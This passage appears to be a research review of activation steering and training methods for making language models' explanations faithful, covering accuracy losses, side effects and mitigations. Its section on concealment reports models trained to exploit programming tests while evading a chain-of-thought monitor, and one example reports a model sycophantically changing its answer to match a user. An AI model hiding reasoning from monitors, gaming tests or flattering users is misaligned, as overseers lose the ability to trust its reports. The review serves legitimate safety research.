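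Compression usually lowers accuracy slightly or not at all, so something else probably differed too. Without steering, Qwen scored 49.9% on the choice between two actions, no better than chance, while GPT-5 scored 98.8%. A 72-billion-parameter model would normally score higher than 49.9%. Perhaps the unsteered run had a problem with answer format that didn't occur in the steered runs.

The steered runs can at least be compared with one another. Raising α from 4 to 10 lowered Llama's combined accuracy by about half a point, and raising it from 4 to 5 lowered Qwen's by 2.8 points. With 500 responses per model and 10% of answers flipping, the confidence interval on each change is ±2.8 points, so even Qwen's drop is borderline significant.

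Huang and colleagues focus on the gap in accuracy between consistent and switching responses, which widened from 2.8 to 4.0 points in Qwen and vanished in Llama at α = 10. At the same flip rate, the uncertainty interval for the change in this gap is almost ±6 points, so both shifts could easily be chance. They also measured accuracy on the scenarios they had used to build the vectors.

Uneven labels also make accuracy hard to interpret in classification tasks. In one of the four parts of the yes-or-no dataset, every item in the sample had the same correct label, and in another part 88.3% did. A vector that made the model favour those labels would raise accuracy without improving its judgement. A faithfulness vector that had encoded a class label could raise or lower accuracy in the same way, so overall accuracy isn't enough to show whether the model's judgement changed.

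### What a sound test would measure

A sound test would run the same questions with and without steering, both with a cue and without one. The difference between the two runs without a cue is steering's effect on ordinary accuracy. In the invented example above, those two runs would show the fall from 81% to 72%, which can't be seen in the runs with a cue.

The test also needs a vector that already makes the model's reasoning more faithful on questions not used to build it. The vector for Gemma-3 12B on MMLU is the obvious candidate. A control with random vectors would show whether any loss of accuracy is specific to the faithfulness direction.

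To measure a change in accuracy to within 2 points, researchers would need about 1,000 questions if 10% of answers flip and about 1,900 if 20% do. MMLU has enough questions for this, though Nguyen and colleagues sampled only 500. Researchers should state the largest loss they would accept before starting, then check that the whole confidence interval falls within that limit. They should also report how many answers flip in each direction. If 15% of answers go from right to wrong and another 15% go from wrong to right, accuracy is unchanged, but a user who relied on the old answers would notice the changes.

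Every question should stay in the test, including those that make the unsteered model loop, and a missing answer should count as wrong. All runs should use the same software, numerical precision and decoding settings.

For text classification, the model should reason before it gives the label, and the researchers should report accuracy for each class. On AG News, steering might cause the model to mislabel some business stories as "world" while correcting an equal number of mistakes on world stories, which would leave overall accuracy unchanged.

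Finally, the test should cover a wide range of strengths, from too weak to affect the reasoning to strong enough to ruin the text. Nguyen and colleagues tried three strengths, which had similar effects on acknowledgement, but they report accuracy changes only for α = 5. We therefore can't tell from their published figures whether weaker steering would bring the same gain in acknowledgement on MMLU without the 7-point loss in accuracy.

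## Why steering harms other abilities, and how the harm can be limited

If the 7-point loss on MMLU wasn't due to chance, the vector interfered with how the model answers exam questions. It could have overlapped with a direction that carries the answer, pushed activations outside the range that later layers normally handle, or drawn attention away from words the model needed. The faithfulness experiments don't show whether any of these caused their losses, so most of the evidence about them comes from steering for other purposes.

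### Overlap with directions that carry the answer

Models often settle on an answer before they write any reasoning. In *Post hoc reasoning in chain of thought*, Cox and colleagues looked for such answers in five models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, using yes-or-no questions such as whether a sentence about sport is plausible. At the last token before the reasoning, they subtracted the average activations for questions the model later answered "no" from the average for those it answered "yes". The resulting direction predicted the final answer with an AUROC of 0.81 to 1.00 on three of the four tasks, and 0.69 to 0.88 on the fourth, logic puzzles, where reasoning helped the models most.

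Steering along such a direction can flip more than half of a model's answers. Random comparison vectors flipped fewer answers for every model and task, but their flip rate also approached 50% as the steering strength increased, as expected if a model is guessing on yes-or-no questions. The difference in flip rates was greatest in the two largest models, which the random vectors affected least.

When steering flipped an answer, the model sometimes invented facts to support the new one. For example, without steering, the model correctly rejected a sentence about the footballer Lionel Messi as implausible. When the vector pushed it towards "yes", it wrote that Messi is a basketball player and accepted the sentence. In other cases, the model stated true facts but drew a conclusion that didn't follow from them. At higher steering strengths, more responses had both faults.

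A faithfulness vector could have the same effect by accident, for example if its training examples have uneven class labels. If its cosine with the answer direction is c, a push of length α moves the activation a distance of αc towards one answer. With α = 5 and c = 0.2, that distance is 1, or a quarter of the gap if the "yes" and "no" averages are 4 apart. Some answers would change, and the model might make up reasons for them, which is the fault that steering was supposed to correct. A test that checks only whether the reasoning mentions a cue would not detect this.

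Even a vector that points towards correct answers can do harm, as Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, found with medical exam questions. Liu studied questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly in at least six of ten attempts but sometimes got wrong after long reasoning, and called these failures overthinking. A probe distinguished them from other failures with 71.6% accuracy, where always choosing the more common label would have scored 66.7%. (The abstract calls the 71.6% "balanced accuracy", but the body of the paper gives 62.3% for that.)

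Liu then tried 29 combinations of vector, layer and strength on 1,273 test questions, and none reliably raised accuracy. Vectors specific to each kind of failure changed accuracy by −0.2 points (95% interval −2.8 to +2.4). Most of each vector lay along a single direction shared by all the kinds of failure, running from the average wrong response to the average right one. Steering towards "right" along this direction lowered accuracy by 12.1 points.

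Removing the overthinking direction from the activations also lowered accuracy, by 3.6 points, whereas removing ten random directions raised it by 0.3 points on average. This suggests that the model uses the overthinking direction, or something that overlaps with it, to answer questions, since removing a direction that only recorded that something had gone wrong should have been harmless. Liu's data can't show which of the two the model uses, but either way, moving activations along the direction disturbs the answers. In three of the steering runs, 38 to 56% of the answers changed, so many answers can change even when accuracy barely does.

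### Why a low cosine is not a safety check

One precaution is to check that a faithfulness vector has a low cosine similarity with the directions that matter for answering. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, tested how well such checks work. They built difference-of-means vectors for 67 behaviours, from concision to refusal, in Gemma-3 4B, Gemma-3 12B and Qwen2.5 7B. In each model, between 47 and 52 of the vectors reliably changed the intended behaviour. They steered with each of these at five strengths, and a judge model scored the responses, about 128,000 per model, on all 67 behaviours.

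Steering one behaviour significantly changed another in 33 to 50% of the pairs of behaviours. The typical significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale, while random vectors moved scores by about 0.007. Cosine similarity explained at most 19% of the variation in these side effects, and the best of several refined versions of the measure explained 23%.

Part of the reason is that cosine is symmetric, so it can't predict side effects that differ depending on which of two behaviors is steered. In Gemma-3 4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects in both directions, 18 to 26% had effects with opposite signs.

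Later layers can also mix directions that start out separate. Suppose that a vector v = (1, 0) enters at one layer, and that a later layer reads some other behaviour from the direction r = (0, 1). The cosine is zero. If the layers in between turn (1, 0) into (1, 0.5), the later layer will nevertheless detect the other behaviour at a strength of 0.5. Ong and colleagues use this idea to forecast side effects from unsteered text. They fit a matrix W that predicts later activations from earlier ones, train a probe r for each behaviour, and calculate

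predicted side effect = (Wv) · r

For the largest predicted effects, the forecast had the right sign 68 to 78% of the time, compared with 50 to 58% for always guessing the more common sign. The forecast was less useful for predicting the effects' size.

These scores are a judge model's ratings of behaviour. They don't measure accuracy, so they don't show how often steering makes answers wrong. A single pattern, from elaborate responses to terse ones, explained about 64% of the variation in side effects, so a disclosure vector that makes a model mention the professor might work partly by making it write more about everything.

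### Activations outside their usual range

A vector can do damage even if it has no overlap with anything the model needs. As Vu and Nguyen (2025), in *Angular Steering*, explain, models such as Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 rescale each activation before the attention heads and the feed-forward network read it. The rescaling keeps the activation's direction but fixes its overall size. If v has length 1 and is at right angles to the activation h, the original content is therefore reduced to a fraction

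|h| / √(|h|² + α²)

of its former strength. With |h| = 5 and α = 5, this is 0.71, so everything the model had represented at that token becomes about 30% weaker. With |h| = 50 it is 0.995, a negligible loss.

For small pushes, the loss is roughly ½(α/|h|)², so doubling α quadruples it, while the push towards the intended behaviour only doubles. This may help explain why steering often looks harmless at low strengths and then quickly ruins the text as the strength increases. This account is simplified, because later layers don't respond in proportion to their input.

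Activation lengths grow steeply from layer to layer, as Vu and Nguyen show for Qwen2.5 7B, so steering with the same α changes activations proportionally much more in an early layer than in a late one. Nguyen, Cox and colleagues used α = 5 at layers ranging from 3 to 41 in their Gemma-3 models. If activations grow similarly in those models, some of these settings were far more disruptive than others.

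The clearest sign of this kind of damage is output that no longer contains an answer. Cox and colleagues found that more responses lacked a readable final answer as they increased the steering strength, and most of their tests ended early for this reason. They attribute the missing answers to activations leaving their usual range.

Overlap is the more likely explanation for Liu's 12-point loss. At a strength of 1.5, the vector was about 17% as long as the activations, and the highest strength tested was 3. By the formula, the original content at a steered layer would have shrunk by at most about 5%, which seems too little to explain the loss.

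### Attention that moves to the wrong words

An attention head compares a query, computed from the current token, with a key for each earlier token. Tokens with higher scores get more of the head's attention. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*, studied steering that adds a vector r to the query q. With k for the key of token j, d for the length of these vectors and λ for the steering strength, the score becomes

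(q · k)/√d + λ(r · k)/√d

Problems arise when r matches some keys better than others, because attention depends only on the differences between tokens' scores. Adding the same amount to every score would change nothing.

Suppose a maths problem gives a price, and an attention head scores the price at 3 and each of nine other tokens at 0. The price gets 69% of the attention. If steering adds 2 to the other nine scores and nothing to the price, its share falls to 23%. This can lead the model to overlook the price. In one of the paper's examples, Llama 3.1 8B, steered towards power-seeking, said that the problem didn't give the cost of a pizza, although it did.

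Attention heads typically rely on few tokens. In texts of about 250 tokens, fewer than 30 received 80% of the attention. Steering often moved attention from these tokens to less informative ones, and the effect grew with steering strength. The harm was greater in long texts. When the model had to find a value hidden in 16,000 tokens, steering lowered its accuracy from 97.8% to 72.6%.

Most faithfulness vectors act on the residual stream, where steering changes the attention heads' queries, keys and values together with the feed-forward networks' outputs. Luo and colleagues steered only the queries to isolate the effect on attention, and they leave the residual stream to future work. A faithfulness vector probably disturbs attention too, but their results don't show how much of its harm comes from that disturbance.

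### How steering compares with prompting

In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) made the broadest comparison of side effects. They tested 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on the 2B and 9B versions of Gemma-2, with up to 500 concepts for the model to express. They measured eleven side effects, including fluency, exam knowledge, mathematics, social bias and refusals, then rescaled each to a common range and averaged them.

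Some activation methods made the model express a concept more strongly than the best prompting method tested, but all of those also caused more side effects. On the 9B model, a method called A-PSR, which learns a vector and varies its strength from token to token, raised the expression score by 1.30 on a scale of 0 to 2, with an average side effect of 0.12. That average combines eleven measures, so it can't be converted into points of accuracy.

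The table gives results for the 2B model on English prompts. All three columns are changes on scales of 0 to 2.

| Method | Gain in expressing the concept | Loss in relevance to the request | Loss in fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Fine-tuning a small set of added weights (LoRA) | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| Optimised vector | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.35 |
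| Difference of means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

Difference of means, the method used to make most faithfulness vectors, produced only a small gain, and its losses in relevance and fluency were nearly as large. Methods that learned their interventions by optimisation generally had better trade-offs than those that didn't.

Prompting may not have the same advantage for faithfulness. A model can easily write about a given concept when asked, but it can report what influenced its answer only if it can identify those influences. Still, in Alon and colleagues' experiments with Llama, prompting the model about outside hints often had a larger effect than steering. Anyone proposing to steer for faithfulness should therefore test a good prompt first and measure the side effects of both.

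### Steering only the explanation

The safest remedy is to start steering only after the model has answered, as Alon and colleagues do in their work on faithfulness. Steering then can't make the answer worse, but it can't improve it either. This method needs no extra data, only a way to tell where the explanation starts.

If the model writes its reasoning before its answer, an experimenter can switch steering off just before the final answer. Cox and colleagues suggest this as a future experiment because they steered the answer tokens as well as the reasoning, so part of the effect may have been a direct push towards "yes" or "no". Accuracy could still fall, because the altered reasoning could influence the answer.

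Steering fewer tokens of the reasoning might also help. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) trained a model with only 3 million parameters on a number puzzle, such as reaching 425 from 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75. The model could backtrack from dead ends. By the end of an attempt, probes could predict whether the answer was right with an AUROC of about 0.94.

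Steering along the same kinds of directions did not usefully improve accuracy. In the tests on attention heads, the best settings corrected 5 of 256 answers but made 3 or 4 correct answers wrong. Steering before every calculation, or at several kinds of token, changed more answers than steering once, but most of the additional changes turned correct answers into wrong ones. A model this small may not behave like a language model, but the result fits the idea that each additional steered token is another chance to cause an error.

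Steering fewer tokens may also remove the gain in faithfulness. When Alon and colleagues steered only the first sentence of Llama's explanations, most of the gain disappeared.

### Steering only when a probe fires

Gated steering adds the vector only when a probe, or another test of the activations, indicates that steering is needed. The model would then answer most ordinary questions without steering. The method needs labelled examples to train the probe and a threshold for deciding when to steer, and it works only as well as the probe does.

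A gate that turns steering on only when a probe detects a hidden cue does little to protect accuracy if the probe is weak. Suppose the probe's scores form two bell curves of equal width, one for reasoning that hides a cue and one for all other reasoning. With an AUROC of 0.65, typical of the probes that Nguyen, Cox and colleagues trained on GPQA, a gate set to detect 80% of hidden cues would also turn steering on for about 62% of other reasoning. If constant steering lowered accuracy on ordinary questions by 5 points, gated steering would still lower it by about 3. With an AUROC of 0.95, the gate would turn steering on for about 7% of other reasoning and lower accuracy by less than half a point. The GPQA probes scored finished responses, whereas a gate has to work while the model is still writing.

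Luo and colleagues compared a gated method called CAST with several alternatives on Llama 3.1 8B. The table gives the average judged strength, from 1 to 4, of power-seeking, wealth-seeking and willingness to accept correction. The other columns give the percentage of correct answers on tests of school science (ARC), everyday situations (HellaSwag) and school mathematics (GSM8K).

| Method | Behaviour | ARC | HellaSwag | GSM8K |
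|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.83 | 66.3 | 70.5 | 75.2 |
| Residual-stream vector | 2.46 | 25.0 | 27.5 | 14.0 |
| Query vector | 2.61 | 34.2 | 38.3 | 22.5 |
| Gated steering (CAST) | 2.08 | 40.5 | 55.0 | 41.8 |
| Rotation (angular steering) | 2.12 | 59.2 | 59.7 | 60.5 |
| Query vector with projection (SKOP) | 2.60 | 65.0 | 65.2 | 66.6 |

The losses are much larger than any in the faithfulness experiments. The ordinary residual-stream vector reduced ARC accuracy to 25%, about what guessing would score with four options. Luo and colleagues chose each steering strength to maximise the target behaviour, without regard to accuracy. They also appear to have steered every layer, whereas Nguyen, Cox and colleagues steered one. The table is therefore better for comparing methods than for predicting how much a faithfulness vector would reduce accuracy.

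CAST kept more accuracy than ungated steering, but it also changed behaviour less, and accuracy on GSM8K still fell by 33 points. Gating has mostly been used to make models refuse harmful requests, where the request itself can trigger the steering. Power-seeking and undisclosed influences on an answer have no such obvious trigger.

Liu also tried a probe-gated vector on 300 medical questions and found no significant improvement. The experiment aimed to correct mistakes, so it provides little evidence about whether a gate would prevent new ones. In work on faithfulness, Bhan and colleagues, Ley and colleagues, and Nguyen, Cox and colleagues all add their vectors without a gate.

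### Projecting out what disturbs attention

If part of a vector moves attention away from important words, removing that part should preserve accuracy. The simplest method removes every component that changes attention in ordinary tasks. Luo and colleagues found that this largely stopped the steering from working, because a query vector acts only by changing attention.

Their method, SKOP, is more selective. It starts with a sample of ordinary tasks, such as maths and reasoning questions. For each head, the researchers find the smallest set of tokens that receives 80% of the attention, and subtract the keys of the remaining tokens from the keys of these important ones. They then find the few directions that account for 90% of these differences and remove them from the steering vector. If u₁ to uₚ are those directions, each with length 1 and at right angles to the others, the new vector is

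r′ = r − (r · u₁)u₁ − … − (r · uₚ)uₚ

The modified vector can still shift attention among the important tokens or among the unimportant ones, but it shifts much less attention between the two groups. The researchers use it only in the 20% of attention heads where the original vector would disturb attention most.

The projected vector changed behaviour almost as much as the original query vector (2.60 and 2.61) and kept far more accuracy. Accuracy on GSM8K was still 8.6 points below that of the unsteered model, a larger loss than any that Nguyen, Cox and colleagues measured. SKOP needs a sample of ordinary tasks, though 250 examples were enough to recover much of the lost accuracy. Switching steering off in the riskiest heads worked less well.

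Luo and colleagues tested SKOP on truthfulness, formatting and the three behaviours in the table, but not on faithful explanations. Their derivation also applies only to vectors added to queries, so someone with a residual-stream faithfulness vector would have to build a new vector for queries or extend the method.

A related idea, closer to what a faithfulness vector needs, would be to subtract its component along the answer direction:

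v′ = v − (v · w)w

where w is the answer direction with length 1. This is easy to compute, but later layers could recreate the overlap, as in the example where (1, 0) became (1, 0.5). Ong and colleagues cite earlier work on personality traits in which setting the vectors at right angles did not stop them from interfering. If the overlap is as large as in Liu's medical study, where about 88% of the overthinking vector lay along the common direction, there may also be too little left of the vector to be useful.

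### Rotating instead of adding

Angular steering turns an activation towards a chosen direction and keeps its length the same. Vu and Nguyen start from a difference of means, such as the average activation for harmful requests minus the average for harmless ones. They choose a second direction to define a plane, and rotate the part of the activation that lies in this plane. If p is that part, b₁ and b₂ are the plane's two axes, and θ is the chosen angle, then

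h′ = h − p + |p| · (cos θ · b₁ + sin θ · b₂)

Everything outside the plane stays as it was.

Adding a fixed vector turns a long activation less than a short one that points the same way. For example, (3, 4) and (30, 40) both make an angle of 53° with the first axis, but adding (5, 0) brings the shorter one to 27° and the longer one only to 49°. Rotation can bring both to 27°, so one setting can work at layers whose activations differ greatly in size.

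Choosing the angle also gives finer control over the kind of response. When asked to create a hoax website, Qwen2.5 7B refused when steered to 20° and complied at 200°. At 300° it declined but offered to make a website about spotting misinformation. A second version of the method rotates only activations that already point towards the target behaviour, which makes it a form of gating.

In the comparison by Luo and colleagues, rotation and CAST changed behaviour by similar amounts, but GSM8K accuracy was 60.5% with rotation and only 41.8% with CAST. Rotation is harder to compare with the ordinary vectors because they changed behaviour much more, so at least some of rotation's accuracy advantage over them could come from steering less.

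Rotation prevents activations from growing too long, but it overwrites whatever the model had stored in the plane of rotation. If the model represents the answer partly in that plane, rotation can change the answer. Vu and Nguyen demonstrate the method on refusal and emotion. The faithfulness experiments described earlier add vectors or change attention weights instead.

### Choosing the strength on held-out accuracy

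Every method above still requires the experimenter to choose a strength or an angle. To limit the harm, the experimenter can divide the questions into three sets, build the vector on one, choose the strength on another and report results on the third. They would choose the strength that most improves faithfulness while keeping the loss of accuracy within a limit set in advance.

The third set is necessary because the best of several noisy results usually looks better than it is. Suppose five strengths each lower accuracy by 4 points, and the experimenter measures each on 150 questions. If 10% of answers flip, each measurement has a standard error of about 2.6 points. The best of five independent measurements would then show a loss of only about 1 point on average. Testing all five on the same questions makes their errors similar, which reduces this bias but doesn't eliminate it. Yang and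 colleagues chose one strength per method using the same questions they reported on, and acknowledge that this makes the results somewhat optimistic.

None of the faithfulness papers described so far reports choosing the steering strength this way. Alon and colleagues chose it based on how readable the text was. Ley and colleagues came closest, since they measured both accuracy and faithfulness at each strength.

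Yang and colleagues found that weak steering sometimes improved abilities it wasn't aimed at, and that reversing the vector removed or reversed those gains. On MMLU, the lowest strength Nguyen, Cox and colleagues tried (α = 2.5) worked as well as the higher ones, so the search for a good strength should start below that. If accuracy falls at every strength that changes the explanations, the experimenter needs a different vector.

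## Training for faithful explanations as an alternative to steering

If every useful steering strength lowers accuracy too much, a developer can train the model instead. Training changes the weights that produce both the answer and the explanation, so it can lower accuracy even when it targets only the explanation. Steering avoids this risk if it starts after the model has answered. Two studies trained models to explain answers they had already given. One found accuracy losses of up to 22 percentage points, and the other didn't measure accuracy.

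### Rewarding explanations that mention what changed the answer

In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B with reinforcement learning, in which a model writes several responses and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. They based the reward on Phi-CCT, an existing faithfulness metric.

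In one of the paper's examples, Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report, and the model must choose whether the motive is to help or to take credit. The experimenter then inserts the word "secretly". If the answer changes, the insertion was influential and a faithful explanation should mention it. If the answer stays the same, the explanation should leave it out. Across a dataset, let a be the number of influential insertions that the explanations mention and b the number they omit. Let c and d be the same counts for insertions without influence. Phi-CCT is the correlation between influence and mention:

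Phi-CCT = (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d))

With a = d = 40 and b = c = 10, the score is 0.6.

A correlation over a dataset can't be used to score a single explanation, so each explanation instead gets a reward of 1 if it mentions an influential insertion or leaves out one that wasn't influential, and 0 otherwise. The model writes 16 explanations for each prompt, and training favours those that score above the average for that prompt. Half the insertions in the data are influential, so a model that always or never mentioned them would get only half the possible reward.

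The insertions were either random words or someone's opinion, such as "My teacher believes the answer is A". The researchers trained on two datasets and held out two others, including StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions. The table shows Phi-CCT before and after training, tested on the kind of insertion used in training.

| Model and insertion | New questions, same datasets | Held-out datasets |
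|---|---|---|
| Llama, opinions | 0.038 → 0.664 | 0.012 → 0.246 |
| Qwen, opinions | 0.058 → 0.607 | 0.048 → 0.691 |
| Llama, random words | 0.048 → 0.536 | −0.073 → 0.070 |
| Qwen, random words | 0.210 → 0.404 | 0.069 → 0.093 |

If both kinds of error are equally common, a score of 0.664 means that whether the explanation mentions a hint matches whether the hint influenced the answer about 83% of the time. The paper's two main scores, 0.664 and 0.691, come from different models and apply only to hints that are opinions. These opinions follow about twenty fixed templates, so even when a held-out dataset has new questions, its hints are familiar. When the hints were random words, neither model learned much that carried over to new datasets.

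In Cheah and colleagues' results table, Llama's Phi-CCT on random words was 0.178 after training on opinions, while training on random words barely changed its score on opinions (0.038 to 0.057). The researchers report the reverse, that training on random words raised the score on opinions to 0.178, and suggest that the model learned an abstract rule linking influence to disclosure.

Some of the improvement may come from repeating the inserted word. In one example, inserting "smilingly" changed Qwen's answer from "yes" to "maybe". Before training, its explanation was that the text didn't mention smiling, which the detector did not count as mentioning the insertion. After training on opinions, the model gave almost the same reason but used the word "smilingly", and it received full credit. The researchers found no general rise in copying from the prompt, but a model can satisfy this detector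 by copying one word.

Cheah and colleagues did not measure task accuracy before and after training. They computed the influence labels from the untrained model, and they acknowledge that the trained model's answers may have drifted. They write in one place that the final scores use the trained model's answers and in another that the scores use the original answers. If the scores use the original answers, they don't measure whether the trained model explains its own decisions.

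### Fine-tuning on the most influential word

In *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) constructed explanations for the model to imitate. They used the 7B and 13B versions of Tulu-2, which is based on Llama 2, and three classification tasks: labelling tweets as positive or negative (Sentiment140), judging whether one sentence implies another (SNLI), and assigning topics to AG News headlines.

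They first found the word w that most affected the model's label ŷ for text x, by replacing each word in turn with a redaction marker:

influence of w = P(ŷ | x) − P(ŷ | x without w)

In "I hate waking up early", that word might be "hate". They then wrote an explanation in one of three styles. An attribution names the word, a redaction repeats the sentence with the word blanked out, and a counterfactual replaces the word to change the label, as in "I love waking up early". An explanation counts as faithful if the edit it implies changes the model's label.

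For each task and style, they trained on about 50,000 constructed explanations, plus 10,000 examples from Tulu-2's original training to limit forgetting. On a sample of tweets, only 30 to 44% of the constructed explanations passed the faithfulness test, presumably because a single word often doesn't decide the label.

The table gives faithfulness and accuracy before and after training, in per cent.

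| Model and style | Tweets, faithfulness | Tweets, accuracy | SNLI, faithfulness | SNLI, accuracy | AG News, faithfulness | AG News, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, attribution | 12.0 → 30.0 | 73.7 → 80.4 | 19.9 → 45.7 | 76.0 → 68.5 | 24.8 → 19.9 | 75.0 → 53.2 |
| 7B, redaction | 10.2 → 27.1 | 73.7 → 78.0 | 24.4 → 35.5 | 76.0 → 70.6 | 23.7 → 32.3 | 75.0 → 74.3 |
| 7B, counterfactual | 17.3 → 24.1 | 73.7 → 70.0 | 7.6 → 17.0 | 76.0 → 74.0 | 8.7 → 24.9 | 75.0 → 63.4 |
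| 13B, attribution | 14.0 → 25.5 | 71.2 → 78.8 | 17.7 → 29.9 | 81.4 → 65.3 | 18.5 → 28.1 | 81.5 → 59.7 |
| 13B, redaction | 11.0 → 20.4 | 71.2 → 77.3 | 31.7 → 30.6 | 81.4 → 70.3 | 14.9 → 26.5 | 81.5 → 80.7 |
| 13B, counterfactual | 30.3 → 59.5 | 71.2 → 79.5 | 24.3 → 19.2 | 81.4 → 69.8 | 4.9 → 41.7 | 81.5 → 81.8 |

Faithfulness rose in 15 of the 18 settings, but accuracy fell in every SNLI setting, by up to 16 points in the 13B model, and by almost 22 points in both models after attribution training on AG News. Doi and colleagues say that accuracy did not drop significantly, but their own results contradict this, because sampling error can't explain losses this large with about 5,000 test examples per task. The training objective covered only the explanations, so the losses are direct evidence that training a model to explain its answers can change those answers.

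The accuracy losses also make the gains in faithfulness harder to interpret. If training makes a model's labels less stable, removing a word will change them more often, whether or not the model has named the right word. Training the 13B model on correct AG News labels instead raised accuracy to 90.5% and lowered attribution faithfulness to 9.9%. Instability can't fully explain the results, because the 7B model lost just as much accuracy on AG News after attribution training and its faithfulness fell. Redacting random words would show how much of the score comes from unstable labels.

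Doi and colleagues also report that gains carried over between styles in the 13B model. On the tweets, training the model to name the important word (attribution) made its redactions and counterfactuals more faithful. But they scored only explanations that followed the instructions, and after that training only 175 of 5,000 redactions and 1,069 counterfactuals did. On AG News, only one redaction did. The evidence for transfer to attribution is stronger, since at least 3,200 explanations qualified in every case. Gains carried over reliably to new tasks only for attribution, and they were modest. Training on tweets raised faithfulness by 7.2 points on SNLI and 4.4 on AG News.

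### Training the reasoning before the answer

In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) trained models of up to 235 billion parameters to mention the cues that influenced their answers. A second model read the chain of thought and predicted how the first would answer without the cue. If the prediction was wrong, the first model rewrote its reasoning to mention the cue's influence. Hase and Potts then trained it on the successful rewrites.

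On SNLI questions with a cue, the share of influenced answers that the second model identified rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. Accuracy usually changed by only 1 or 2 points. This training also did far better than the best prompt the researchers tried. One trained model had to judge whether eating a husband's last doughnut was wrong, after the user had said it wasn't. The model argued that it was wrong, but then wrote that it would adjust its response to match the user's view, and did so.

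The gains were much smaller outside this kind of test. Training on varied related questions instead of cues improved predictions by about 2 points, and on two of the four datasets the improvement came from changes in the answers rather than better reasoning. Training with cues also helped little with cues that argue against an option.

A model can also learn to predict its own behaviour without learning to explain it. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, trained models to predict whether a given edit to the prompt would change their own behaviour. This skill carried over to new kinds of prompts, including planted hints. When they trained a model on open-ended explanations, its explanations helped weaker models predict its behaviour, but misled stronger ones with specific claims that were often wrong. Similarly, Cheah and colleagues trained models to detect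 influential insertions, but the models still didn't mention the insertions in their explanations.

### How training can teach concealment

If training penalises a model whenever a monitor detects a plan to cheat in its reasoning, the model can avoid the penalty by not cheating or by cheating without writing about it. Baker and colleagues (2025) warned that this training can produce the second behaviour.

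In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to pass visible programming tests while evading a monitor that read its chain of thought. In the version they selected for study, 86.3% of solutions exploited the visible tests instead of solving the problem, and the monitor caught only 1.4% of these.

Drori and colleagues (2025) describe a risk that training can also cause this problem when it scores only the output. Reinforcement learning makes both a rewarded output and the reasoning before it more likely. If reasoning that omits an awkward fact tends to lead to outputs that score well, training can reinforce the omission even though nobody scores the reasoning.

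The danger is smaller in the two studies of explanations given after the answer, because they reward disclosure, but the outdated labels that Cheah and colleagues used could still create it. Suppose a teacher's opinion did not affect the untrained model's answers but begins to affect them during training. The label would still be "no influence", so the model would be rewarded for not mentioning the opinion.

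Difference-of-means steering avoids this pressure because it doesn't repeatedly reward a model for text that satisfies a judge. Steering protects less against it when researchers optimise the vector to fit a target passage, or choose the layer and strength by the faithfulness score. Even then, they can still compare the steered model with the unsteered one.

Training can also undo some concealment. Anwar and colleagues rewarded their evasive model for reasoning that carried more information about its output, without using feedback from a monitor. They also limited how much the output for a given chain of thought could change. Test exploitation fell to 26.6% of solutions on average, and the monitor caught 37.4% of the remaining cases. This is a large improvement, though the monitor still missed most of the remaining cases.

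### Choosing between steering and training

An operator can remove a steering vector at once, or change its strength for each request. This advantage is smaller when training adds a detachable set of weights, as in the work by Doi and colleagues and Hase and Potts, because the operator can remove those too. Steering usually needs less data than training. Nguyen and colleagues built their vectors from a few hundred to about a thousand responses, while Cheah and colleagues used 6,000 training examples and about 60 hours on one graphics card for each model. But Hase and Potts trained on only about 1,000 questions.

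Steering requires access to a model's activations, which companies rarely provide when they offer a model only over the internet. Some do offer fine-tuning, so Ley and colleagues could train GPT-3.5 but not steer it. A steering vector also works only in the model it came from, so a developer must derive and test a new one for each model. Training has a similar problem when it uses a model's own behaviour as the target, because an insertion that sways Llama may not sway Qwen.

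The measured gains from steering are small or uneven. Bhan and colleagues' vectors raised overall faithfulness by at most four or five points, and Nguyen and colleagues found a large effect in only one model on one dataset. Training has produced some larger numbers, but most of the scores measure different things, so a 0.664 on one scale can't be compared with a 26-point gain on another. Phi-CCT is a correlation, the score used by Doi and colleagues is the share of edits that change a label, and Nguyen and colleagues count mentions of a cue.

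That 26-point gain, for the 12B model on MMLU, depends heavily on the choice of metric. Phi-CCT, calculated from the approximate counts with following the professor as a proxy for influence, is about 0.10 without steering and 0.12 with it. The score barely changes because the steered model mentioned the professor more often whether or not it followed him.

To compare steering with training fairly, researchers would steer one copy of a model, train another, and test both on the same questions for faithfulness and accuracy. Ley and colleagues came closest to this when they compared head editing with fine-tuning.
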